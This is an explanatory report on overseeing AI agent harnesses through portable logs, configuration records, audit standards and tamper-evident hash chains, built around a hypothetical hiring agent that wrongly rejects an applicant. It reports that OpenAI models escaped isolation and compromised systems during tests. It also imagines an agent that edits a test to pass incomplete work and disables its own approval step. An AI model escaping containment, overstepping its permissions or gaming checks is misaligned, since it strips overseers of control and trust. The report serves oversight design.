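# Regulatory oversight of the environments in which AI agents run: logs, interfaces and audit access

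## The systems that run AI agents, and who controls them

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can open files, query a database, send messages or change records, and it may run for hours without anyone approving each step. To find out what an agent did and why, a regulator therefore has to examine the surrounding software as well as the model.

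Engineers call that software the *harness*. It supplies the model with context, runs the actions the model requests, applies permissions and keeps data between steps. The harness, its isolated workspace, the stored data and the hosting service together make up the agent's *execution environment*. Three things can open an execution environment to outside oversight: logs that people can read without the product that wrote them, published specifications of the messages its parts exchange, and auditor access to the agent's stored data. All three depend on who runs the harness, because that party usually writes the logs and holds the data.

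In a hypothetical case, an employer advertises for electricians, receives 400 applications and screens them with a product from a recruitment-software company. That company built the product on an agent service that another firm, the *platform provider*, runs on its own servers. The platform provider supplies both the model and the harness. The agent reads each application, compares it with the job's requirements and writes "advance" or "reject", with a reason, into the employer's applicant database. It rejects application 287 for lack of a licence, although the applicant is a licensed electrician whose licence is in a second attachment. No recruiter looks at the decision before the refusal goes out.

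The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work. The recruitment-software company is the *system provider*, which in EU law means the company that places an AI system on the market under its own name. The applicant has no account with any of the three firms.

### One turn of an agent

An agent works in a loop, and each pass through the loop is a turn. At application 287 a turn might go like this:

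1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will receive on this turn: the recruitment company's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the employer's job requirements and some part of the history so far.
2. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns its output.
3. The output contains a *tool call*, a request for an action on another system. Here the request is to open the files attached to application 287.
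4. The harness checks the request against its permission rules. It can let the call through, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves.
5. The harness runs the tool, which fetches the files from the employer's database.
6. The harness stores the result, adds it to the history, and either starts another turn or stops.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, reduces the loop to three procedures around a model. The first, *C*, builds a context *c* from the current state *s*, so that *c* = *C*(*s*). The model then produces an action *a*, with probabilities that depend only on *c*. The second procedure, *U*, takes *s* and *a*, carries out the action and returns an observation and a new state. The third, *T*, decides when to stop. Earlier steps can affect the model's action only through *c*. If *U* fetches the first attachment and drops the second,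 the licence in the second never reaches the model, and a better model would not find it either.

Several kinds of limit can apply to a tool call. A *sandbox* limits the agent's code to certain resources, such as particular folders or network addresses. Permission rules govern what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats the two as separate components because each can fail while the other works. A sandbox could keep the screening agent out of the payroll system and still let it reject a qualified applicant, since its job requires writing to the applicant database. Written instructions are weaker than either, because the model may not comply if the recruitment company's prompt tells it to leave doubtful cases to a recruiter. A permission rule that holds every rejection for approval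 does not depend on the model's compliance.

*Agent state* is everything the system keeps between steps that can affect later behaviour: context, memory, files, permissions and pending tasks. A *transcript* is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one run. In a long run, the model's context comes to differ from the transcript because a model can process only so much text at once. Many harnesses therefore use *compaction*, which replaces a long session history with a shorter version. By application 287, the model may be working from a summary of the screening rules and the first 250 applications. A complete transcript would still contain the original rules, so an investigator who read it could wrongly conclude that they were still in the model's context.

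The wrongful rejection therefore has several possible explanations. The model may have misread the licence, and only that would be the model's fault. Otherwise, the file tool may have returned only one attachment, or compaction may have dropped the line about where licences can appear. The applicant database, which is outside the execution environment, may also have delivered another person's file. Whatever the cause, someone had set up the product so that rejections took effect without a recruiter's involvement.

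### Who runs the harness

Much the same harness can run in different places, and the place largely decides who is able to look into the applicant's complaint.

| | On the user's machine | Hosted by the deployer | Hosted by the platform provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the logs | The harness, usually into the user's own files | The deployer's servers | The platform provider's service |
| Who holds the state | The user | The deployer | The platform provider |
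| Who can change the configuration | The user, within any policy an administrator enforces | The deployer's engineers | The provider; customers can change the settings it offers them |

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code commonly run on the user's own machine, where the user has access to the logs and can change most of the setup. Gertler and colleagues compiled an illustrative record for Claude Code from its public documentation. The parts that the user can change include the instruction files, the tools, the choice of model, the permission rules and the sandbox settings. They found no dedicated record of such changes, so an investigator would have to reconstruct them from session logs, permission events and differences between file versions. The model often still runs on its supplier's servers, in which case the supplier receives the requests but does not necessarily learn what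 the harness did with the answers.

A deployer that hosts the harness itself can see the most. It can install an open-source harness and put its own recorder between the harness and the model. Wang and colleagues did this in their experiments, using a proxy to store the request, the response and the amount of text processed for every model call across five harnesses. The obstacles are money and skill. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a July 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, Liu writes that building a competent harness costs about as much as running the model, but gives no figures. Organisations without strong engineering teams may end up on hosted services they cannot easily inspect.

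On such a service, the platform provider runs the loop. Customers see only what the provider exposes, and they may receive some of the stored state only in an encoded form that they can send back but cannot read. The provider can also change how and when compaction happens.

The recruitment case has this last arrangement, with one more company in the middle. The employer sets the job requirements and decides whether recruiters confirm rejections. The recruitment-software company writes the instructions and selects the tools and the model. The platform provider controls storage, compaction and updates to the harness. When the applicant complains, the employer has little more than the entry in its own database. It has to ask the recruitment-software company for the transcript, and that company can pass on only what the platform provider lets it retrieve.

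The applicant may not need the transcript. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what action concerned them, what authority it was taken under, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Public documents seldom explain how to get a correction. Of the 63 papers, manuals and other public sources about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 40 clearly showed how tool calls are handled, 2 showed how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 showed how to challenge one. They chose sources rich in technical detail rather than a representative sample, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the counts measure disclosure and are weak evidence of what companies do in practice.

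### Why approving a model does not settle how the agent behaves

The same model can run in a harness that sends out job rejections unreviewed or in one that holds them for a recruiter, and approval of the model does not distinguish between the two. The evidence on whether the harness also changes how well an agent works is more mixed than the headline figures suggest.

The best-known figure comes from *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on 50 feature requests from the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks (12%) in Cursor, a commercial harness, and one (2%) in the open-source OpenCode. If Cursor's six include the one solved in OpenCode, the results differ on five tasks, all in Cursor's favor. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in sixteen, so the gap could be due to chance.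 The tests check the text of each proposed code change without compiling or running the app, and all the tasks come from one codebase. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did better in OpenCode (6%) than in Cursor (2%).

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. But swapping models inside one harness moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, and gaps that small are easy to reverse. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite earlier work in which scores differed by up to 6 points across ten repeats of the same setup.

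Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They also reran combinations with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons leave out. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. Cost varied more, by a factor of three to four on one model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, had found a similar pattern on 50 tasks, with pass rates 0 to 8 points apart and a 40-fold gap in text processed per solved task.

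Among mature coding harnesses, the choice of harness seems unlikely to have a large general effect on success, but it can matter for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, and Liu and Han identified a probable cause. When a response hit a length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of these tasks, but too few to rule out chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The way a harness handles length limits could leave an application half-read, and the model's documentation would not mention it.

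The harness seems to matter more when the material outgrows the model's context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 coding tasks, with the context limited to 20,480 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. One configuration supplied the full conversation. The other shortened older tool results as the context filled and responded when work stalled or repeated itself. The first completely solved 43 tasks and the second 72. Lewis tested the two changes together, so the results do not separate their effects. Current models usually have much larger contexts, but four hundred applications with attachments in one session could still fill them.

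Nearly all of this concerns programming. The medical study is closer to the recruitment case because its 107 tasks include screening, such as finding every eligible clinical trial among hundreds of candidates. Across five models and five harnesses, Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model. Harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent gave any answer than in how good its answers were on the questions answered in common. The models were fairly small and had downloadable weights, so the share may differ for the strongest commercial systems.

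None of these scores measures whether an agent oversteps its authority, which a regulator may care about more. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how prone a model is to compromise infrastructure in such tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. The result comes from a single evaluation that OpenAI designed and ran on its own models, and the announcement does not give the underlying rates. Because the harness and prompt changed together, the figure does not show how much of the drop came from enforced limits and how much from instructions that a model could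 ignore.

### The harness as a separate object of governance

Liu concludes from such evidence that rules should distinguish the model, the harness configuration and the application that users see, and that approval of one should not carry over to the others. In Liu's reading, most existing instruments address models or whole AI systems, so an approval can authorise by default whatever harness surrounds the model. Liu argues that regulators and buyers should ask which model runs and also "under what runtime conditions is the model allowed to act?" The proposed documentation would cover the loop, tools, permission policy, context handling, retention rules, sandbox and routing of model calls. Requirements would be heavier for an agent that writes to databases or handles sensitive personal data than for a read-only internal assistant, so the screening agent would face the heavier requirements.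 The proposal is one researcher's and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the university's position.

Liu concedes that "harness" is a recent and contested term, and it could be seen as a new name for what programmers already call a framework or an orchestration layer. Liu's case rests on keeping the three approvals separate, whatever term is used. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition. While a task is under way, a harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools, actively manage its context, and include at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. A development kit that does not yet build the loop does not qualify. Two companies could use the same framework to build harnesses with opposite permission rules, so a regulator who had examined the framework would know little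 about either harness.

The word "harness" does refer to something real, then, but its boundaries are unclear. Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components and exclude the model, while Liu's eight layers include it. Gertler and colleagues also point out that developers now train models with particular harnesses, which makes the two harder to separate. A legal rule would need a definition that two inspectors could apply to the same product with the same result.

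The speed of change is probably the harder problem. Popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite, and customers change settings between releases. If a regulator had to approve each version in advance, that version would be out of date by the time it was approved. The proposal looks more workable as a duty to record which configuration was in use, with a new review when tools or permissions change significantly. Evaluators would still have to test the model and harness together, as Liu also recommends, because the measured effects so often depend on the combination. Separate records of the two would let an investigator see which one had changed. For application 287, the investigator would need to find out which version of the harness ran that day, what its file tool returned, and who had decided that a rejection could be issued without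 a recruiter.

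## What a portable log records

A *log* is a time-ordered record of events in an agent's run, and it can hold the facts an investigator needs about application 287. The log is *portable* if its format is documented and people can export and understand it without the product that wrote it. An exported log is useful only if it contains the right fields.

### Five questions and the fields they require

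An investigator will want to know who asked for the work, which system did it, what information the system had, who permitted the action and what changed as a result.

To answer the first question, the log must record which account started the run, which organisation is behind that account and what instruction the account gave. In the recruitment case, the employer probably started the run. But the recruitment-software company might have started it while testing its product, or the platform provider might have started it while rerunning a failed job.

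The log needs to include the exact versions of the model, the harness and the product, along with the settings in force, because a product name alone does not identify the system. It also needs to include the inputs and tool results, to show what information the system had. If compaction has shortened the history, the log also needs to include the shortened text, because the model received that version.

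To show that an action was permitted, the log needs the rule that applied, its version, the result of the check and the name of any person who approved. An empty approver field is useful only if the format distinguishes "nobody approved this" from "nobody recorded it". To show the action's effect, the log needs the record that changed and its value before and after, preferably with confirmation from the system that made the change. Without that confirmation, a harness can show that it sent a request to the applicant database, but not that the entry changed.

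Every event also needs a timestamp, its own identifier, an identifier for the run, and a pointer to the event that led to it.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance on agents to accompany the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They recommend that developers also record "reasoning traces", meaning how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. These traces can give an investigator leads. But the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer, so a record of the files it received is better evidence than its own explanation.

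### Traces, audit logs and transcripts

An employer who asks a supplier for "the logs" may get a record that somebody designed for another purpose.

Engineers use *operational traces* to find out why software is slow or failing. A trace shows how long each step took, which steps failed and which calls triggered others. Engineers can usually tolerate losing part of a trace. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's agent-governance toolkit, shows how this tolerance can carry over into audit records. The draft requires software to record every event relevant to governance, but forbids that software to delay the agent. When the queue of unsaved events is full (1,024 events by default), the software discards the oldest one and adds to a count of lost events. This design is reasonable for monitoring, but in an audit record the discarded event could be the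 permission check for application 287.

An *audit log* covers fewer events and focuses on responsibility. It records who asked, what rule applied, who approved and what changed. A transcript lets an investigator reread the agent's work, but it may omit the permission rules, the settings and what happened in the applicant database afterwards. It is also long and, in this case, full of other applicants' personal data.

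Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose keeping a transcript and an audit record together for programming agents. They work at JFrog, a company that sells tools for storing and distributing software. The transcript of each session is as complete as the harness can make it, and includes prompts, tool arguments and results. When the work ends in a code change, a second, signed statement identifies the change, the sessions that affected it and an accountable owner. Without that link, a person who starts from the code change could not find the right transcript. The idea carries over well to recruitment, because a rejected applicant also starts from the outcome. The paper presents only a design and does not report the components in operation.

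Bengio and colleagues describe an "action ledger", proposed by OpenAI, that would let users check what an agent did for them, and Google's more detailed logs for operators. The rejected applicant is neither a user nor an operator, so they would see these records only if someone passed them on.

### Five records of the configuration

A list of actions leaves out much of the configuration behind them. Gertler and colleagues propose five records to fill that gap. In the recruitment case they would contain the following:

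1. **What ships at release.** Version 4.2 of the screening product, with its model, tools, instructions and permission rules.
2. **What may change afterwards, and on whose authority.** The employer may edit the job requirements and decide whether a recruiter must approve rejections. Only the recruitment-software company may change the tools.
3. **The configuration when a run starts.** The settings this employer had in force on the morning of the screening.
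4. **Material changes during the run.** For example, a manager switches off the approval step.
5. **The configuration and outcome when the run ends.**

A change is material if it alters the model, the ability to keep and reverse changes, or any of the eight harness components that Gertler and colleagues distinguish. Each entry gives the old and new values, who or what requested the change, the authority for it, how long it applied and whether anyone reversed it.

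The first record alone is not enough. Suppose the documentation for version 4.2 states that a recruiter confirms every rejection, and the employer then turns that step off. The documentation still correctly describes what the company shipped, but not what the applicant encountered. Gertler and colleagues note that a list of tools or a permission policy can change without a new release. Even a harness that never alters itself needs a start-of-run record if the customer's settings differ from the defaults. On a hosted service, the platform provider could also change how compaction works without any change to the recruitment company's release document.

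The record of changes during the run matters most when agents can edit their own setup. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool write access, and then disables that tool's approval step. Each change may not look alarming on its own, but together they remove most of the control. Comparing the start and end configurations would reveal the changes but not their order. If the agent restored the old settings before finishing, the comparison would show no changes.

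The five records require fairly few resources because they do not include every tool call. This also means they cannot replace an event log. They would show that the approval step was off, but not that the file tool returned only one attachment. Existing products do not produce all five records in full. Gertler and colleagues, relying on Claude Code's documentation, found that it creates neither the start-of-run nor the end-of-run record by itself.

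Gertler and colleagues say the public version of a harness description can leave out source code and private prompts, provided that authorised checkers can get the originals. This is their answer to companies that may object that the description gives away their designs. The recruitment case presents a more practical difficulty, because three firms each hold part of the configuration and none could write a complete start-of-run record alone.

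### A log for application 287

Here is a log that would settle most of the applicant's complaint. All the details are invented.

| | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:30:00 | Run starts | Run 5521, requested by recruiter R-14 at the employer; product 4.2, harness build 881, exact model version; rule 3 holds rejections for approval |
| 2 | 09:10:12 | Setting changes | Manager H-2 changes rule 3 from "hold" to "allow" |
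| 3 | 11:42:05 | Compaction | A summary replaces the screening instructions and applications 1 to 250; the log keeps a copy of the summary |
| 4 | 11:58:20 | Tool call | Get all attachments for application 287 |
| 5 | 11:58:21 | Tool result | Reply to event 4: one file, "CV.pdf"; no error |
| 6 | 11:58:29 | Model output | Reject; reason: "no licence supplied" |
| 7 | 11:58:29 | Permission check | Rule 3, as changed in event 2, allows the write; no approver |
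| 8 | 11:58:30 | Database write | Application 287 goes from "under review" to "rejected"; database receipt 99120 |

The employer's database lists two attachments for application 287, but event 5 shows that only one arrived. The model therefore never received the licence, and the investigator can now examine the file tool and its connection to the database. Events 2 and 7 show why no recruiter caught the mistake.

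Now remove one field at a time, leaving the rest of the log intact.

Without the account in event 1, the investigator cannot tell who asked for the screening. The employer and the recruitment company could each say the other started the run.

The harness build, also in event 1, helps identify *which system acted*. Suppose the platform provider repaired the file tool in build 882. Without the build number, nobody could tell from the log whether application 287 went through the faulty version, or which of the other 399 applicants' cases should be reviewed again.

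The file name in event 5 is the most valuable field for finding the cause, because it shows what information the agent acted on. Without it, the investigator could not tell whether the words "no licence supplied" resulted from a tool losing the second attachment or from the model overlooking a licence it had received. The investigator also needs the copy of the summary in event 3 to check whether the instructions on what counts as a licence survived compaction.

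If event 2 did not include H-2, the log would still show that no recruiter approved the rejection, but not who had allowed the agent to reject people without review. The order of the entries would show that the change came before application 287 even if the event had no recorded time. The exact time would matter for applications that the agent was handling at about 09:10.

The receipt and the new status in event 8 establish the *effect*. Event 7 shows only that the harness allowed the write. The database could still have refused it, and a person could have entered the rejection by hand later.

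Event 5 also has a field that points to event 4. Without this pointer, the investigator may be unable to match the single file to application 287 if the agent handles several applications at once.

### Syntax, meaning and identifiers

A log that is portable at one level may still be useless at another. The lowest level is syntax, which determines whether ordinary software can open the file. Many logs are portable at this level because they use JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values.

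Agreeing on what the fields mean is harder. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which a "decision" is a choice the agent makes, such as approving or rejecting something. In Microsoft's draft, the "decision" field holds the result of a policy check (allow, deny, escalate or warn). For application 287, Sharif's format would record "reject" and Microsoft's would record "allow". A program that merged the two logs by field name would put both values in one column, where they would seem to conflict even though both are correct.

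The word "success" can also mislead. In Sharif's format it means that an action completed as intended, so the wrongful rejection would count as a success because the database accepted it. Microsoft's more detailed type of log entry has an optional outcome field that defaults to "success". A reader unaware of this default could mistake it for evidence that somebody had checked the outcome.

The last level is identifiers that link records across organisations. The employer knows the applicant as number 287, the recruitment company may use a job number, and the platform provider knows only run 5521. All three could keep excellent logs and still be unable to match them. Kainan and Hershman face a similar problem in programming, where a code change often has no identifier until the agent has finished, so their signed statement makes the connection afterwards. Recruitment is easier because the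 application has a number from the start. The firms would have to agree to send that number, or a substitute that does not reveal the applicant's identity, with every request and to store it in its own field.

Engineers partly solve this problem with a trace identifier, a code sent with a request from one service to the next. It works across companies only if each one forwards and keeps it. Microsoft's draft allows such identifiers but doesn't require them.

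### Where the formats stand

Four efforts come up most often in discussions of a common format, but none was a finished standard for agent logs at its last known stage.

| | Last known status | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Public, but marked as in development at the start of 2026 | Names for model calls, agent runs and tool calls | Who permitted an action; recording content is optional |
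| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | An individual's draft with an expiry date of 29 September 2026 | Eleven mandatory fields and a file structure | Who asked; what the calls and results contained |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | What a logging system should be able to do | The exact file format |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment from 28 May 2026 | How companies under the EU's AI Act choose events to log | Much of the choice, which depends on each company's risk analysis |

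OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose conventions engineers already use to trace requests through ordinary software. Its generative-AI conventions give standard names to facts such as which model was requested, which model answered and which tool ran. By default they leave out prompts, tool arguments and results, which can be bulky and sensitive. They are a good basis for operational traces, and many companies could adopt them without replacing their monitoring systems. An investigator would still need separate records of what the agent was permitted to do and what its actions changed.

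Sharif's document is a first draft by one person at a small security company. It appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet protocols, but it is not a standard. Anyone can submit a draft there, and no IETF group had adopted this one. The format requires every session to have an identifier of a standard type, but the session identifiers in the draft's own example do not fit that type, so strict checking software would reject the example.

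The mandatory fields in Sharif's draft cover the agent's identity and version, the action and its outcome, and links that make the log *tamper-evident*, meaning people can detect later changes. The draft has an optional field for a person who overrides the agent but no field for the person who requested the work. The model's name is optional in both this draft and Kainan and Hershman's session log, so a company could comply fully with either format without recording which model its agent used.

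Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard numbered 24970, a log entry can include a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. The draft does not impose a single schema, and its model for arranging the data is only an example. It does require technical documentation that specifies the data structures a product uses, where applicable. Two recruitment products could therefore meet the standard with different formats, and an investigator would have to learn both, with the documentation as a guide.

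The draft's treatment of errors fits the recruitment case less well. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical-engineering association, lists the information that logs must capture, most of which concerns errors: codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and recovery. The file tool in event 5 reported no error. ISO/IEC also lists user requests and their outcomes as triggers for logging, so the run could still be logged, but a company that concentrated on errors would probably miss the lost attachment.

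The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international document supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. The European draft would affect recruitment agents, among other systems, because *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes agents that screen CVs as high-risk under the Act.

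CEN's draft defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur, so the failure to deliver a second attachment in application 287 could count as one. That is better than a rule that covers only reported errors. The draft's definition of traceability is less helpful to the applicant. For the AI Act's purposes, it means that an authority or the system provider can reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A screening agent could pass that test while rejecting a qualified electrician, because screening applications is its intended purpose.

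The draft defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected is unaware of it. A company that took discrimination or wrongful exclusion seriously in its risk analysis would have reason to log the evidence behind each rejection, but one with a thinner analysis might log much less. The draft explains events with examples such as sensor readings, device states and processor load, which offer little guidance to someone deciding how to record a tool call.

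The timetable is also unsettled. In October 2025, CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, adopted exceptional measures to have the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). CEN's catalogue entry for the logging draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. Even after publication, following the standard would not immediately give companies a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must first review the standard and submit it for listing in the EU's Official Journal.

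DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) invited comments in Germany until 7 October 2026 on a separate draft about human oversight. The rules on who must approve an action may therefore end up in a different document from the rules on logging it. A product team would have to read the two together to make sure that approvals were logged.

### One tool call in two formats

Events 4 and 5, the request for the attachments and the reply, show what a log can lose in conversion. Suppose the recruitment company keeps a session log of the kind Kainan and Hershman propose and converts it to Sharif's format for an outside investigator.

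| In the session log | In Sharif's format | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name: "get attachments" | Tool name | Survives |
| Arguments: application 287, all files | Hash of the arguments | The text disappears |
| Result: "CV.pdf" and its contents | Hash of the result; size optional | The file name and contents disappear |
| Identifier shared by call and result | Pointer from the result to the call | Survives in another form |
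| Harness name and version | Agent version | The harness name has no field of its own |
| No required equivalent | Level of trust in the agent's identity | The converter has to supply a value |

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software computes from data and that nobody can turn back into that data. Anyone who has the same data can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Sharif uses hashes to keep personal data out of the audit log. Companies that want to keep the originals must store them in a separate system, linked by record number.

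The converted log would show that the agent called the file tool and that the tool replied. It would no longer show that there was one file instead of two, which explains the rejection. An investigator who had both attachments could try to recover this fact by computing the hash of each possible reply and looking for a match. This works only if the investigator can reproduce the reply exactly, since even an added timestamp would change the hash. The optional size field might help. Exporting the separate store along with the log is safer, so a demand for "the audit log" alone would be too narrow.

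In the last row, Sharif's format requires one of five trust levels, from no verification of the agent's identity to full mutual authentication, but the session log has no required field for this. If the converter fills in the lowest level, the investigator will mistake that placeholder for a finding that the agent's identity was not verified.

Information can be lost even between two formats in one company's toolkit. Microsoft's draft describes an adapter that converts its newer governance events into its older audit entries. The listed mapping carries over seven fields, including the agent, the action and the decision, but omits the session, the resource, the policy name and the trace identifier. A programmer could put these in the older entry's space for extra data, but a program that followed only the listed mapping would drop them. The record for application 287 could then show that an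 agent received permission for a write, but not which applicant it concerned or which policy allowed it.

A regulator who specifies a log format therefore needs to test the conversion as well as the format. A simple test would be to export a run, give the file to someone who has no access to the product, and ask them the five questions.

### What deployed agents offer

Public evidence about commercial products is thin. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 deployed agents, mainly from public information. For many of the enterprise products, it was unclear whether any monitoring of individual runs existed. Twelve of the 30 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit.

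Like Shi and DiFranzo's counts, these findings mainly measure disclosure. But the figure of twelve probably does not overstate the problem for investigators, because the standard for usage monitoring is easy to meet. A dashboard that shows only how many tasks an agent ran, or how much they cost, would count, but it would not help answer any of the applicant's questions. An employer choosing a screening product would learn more from a sample export than from a statement that the product "supports logging".

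### The precedent of vehicle crash recorders

Regulators have dealt with a similar problem in cars. Many cars contain an event data recorder, which stores measurements from the moments around a crash. Manufacturers once chose what to record and in what format, and investigators could not always read the results. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration responded in 2006 with a rule, 49 CFR Part 563.

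Manufacturers can choose whether to install a recorder, but any recorder in a vehicle that the rule covers must store the same 15 data elements, including speed, braking, the driver's seat-belt status and airbag deployment. The rule also sets ranges, accuracy and sampling rates, so that data from different makers' cars is largely comparable. Manufacturers must make sure that a tool for retrieving the data is commercially available within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale.

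The same pairing would suit agents. A list of required fields would stop a company from omitting the permission rule or the tool result, and a retrieval duty would stop it from recording them in a form that only its own staff could read. The American rule also shows that regulators can standardise the record without dictating how the machine is built, which is attractive for agents because harnesses change far faster than cars.

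However, the retrieval duty is weaker than full portability, because a manufacturer can keep its internal format secret and license a company to sell the reader. If a platform provider did the same, investigators could read the log only while the provider or its licensee kept the reader working. A documented export format would avoid that dependence. It should be easier to provide for an agent's log, which is already data on a server, than for a recorder inside a damaged car.

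Choosing when to record is harder for agents than for cars. A crash recorder has a physical trigger, such as a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds, so it can discard data from ordinary driving. The rejection of application 287 looked like all the other rejections when it happened. Weeks might pass before the applicant complained, so the harness would have to record the required fields for all 400 applications.

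## Showing that a log is complete and unaltered

The log for application 287 is awkward for two of the firms. Event 2 shows that a manager at the employer switched off the approval step, and event 5 suggests a fault in the platform provider's file tool. Either firm might prefer a different log, so an investigator has to check three claims before relying on this one:

- Nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it. This would be false if someone had removed manager H-2's name from event 2 after the complaint.
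- Nothing is missing. This would be false if the harness had never recorded event 2.
- The entries match what happened. This would be false if event 5 listed two files when only one arrived.

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that financial auditors already test separately whether recorded events happened and whether every event was entered in the books.

| Technique | Unchanged? | Nothing missing? | Matches what happened? |
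|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain held entirely by the log's keeper | Only against accidents and people without full access | No | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree, with a checkpoint held elsewhere | Yes, from the checkpoint onwards | No | No |
| Numbering of events by an outside observer | No | Yes, for events the observer sees | No |
| Comparison with a record the agent does not write | Partly, where the two records overlap | Yes, for actions that must reach that record | Yes, for details that both contain |

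### Hash chains and checkpoints

A *hash chain* links log entries by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is event number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose an editor removes H-2's name from event 2. A checker who recalculates that event's hash gets a value different from the stored h_2. The editor can replace h_2 with the new value, but the stored h_3 depends on the old one, so the mismatch moves to event 3. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every hash from h_2 to h_8.

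That takes only seven calculations, which a computer can do in well under a second. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening layer for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its audit log. An administrator who controls both the log and the checking software can rewrite the log from any point and rebuild the chain. The administrator can also cut entries off the end. Events 1 to 5 form a valid chain by themselves, so a checker who received only those five would find no mismatch and no rejection.

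If calculating the hashes requires a secret key, an employee who can write to the storage but does not have the key cannot rebuild the chain after changing an entry. A digital signature similarly ties the entries to whoever holds the signing key. Neither protects against a platform provider that holds the key itself.

The remedy is a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, held by someone who does not control the log. If the provider gives the employer h_8 and the count of eight at noon, a chain that someone rebuilds later will end in a different hash, and a shortened log will have the wrong count. The employer can hold the checkpoint without receiving any of the log's contents.

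A checkpoint protects only the entries in the log when the provider issues it. With a checkpoint every hour on the hour, an insider would have about 50 minutes to rewrite event 2, which happened at 09:10, and 90 seconds to rewrite event 8. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for rewriting.

Who holds the checkpoints matters more than the technology used. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires people to trust the operator. Its design stores checkpoints on a blockchain, as does *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). A timestamping service, a regulator, or a customer whose interests differ from the provider's could hold them instead. The employer could also print the checkpoint in the refusal email, so that the applicant would have a copy before any dispute began.

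### Merkle trees

Checking a hash chain becomes unwieldy when one log holds many customers' events. To confirm that event 8 belongs to a log of a million events, an investigator would need every later entry up to the checkpoint, many of which would concern other companies.

A *Merkle tree* arranges the hashes so that the investigator needs very few of them. For the eight events in run 5521, the log's keeper would build it like this:

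1. Hash each event, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
3. Do the same again, which gives two.
4. Join those two and hash them, which gives a single *root*. The root serves as the checkpoint.

To prove that event 2 is in the log, the keeper supplies an *inclusion proof* made up of three hashes: the hash of event 1, the combined hash of events 3 and 4, and the combined hash of events 5 to 8. The investigator hashes event 2, combines the result with these three in order, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of events it can hold and adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels can hold 1,048,576 events, so a proof for a log of a million events needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

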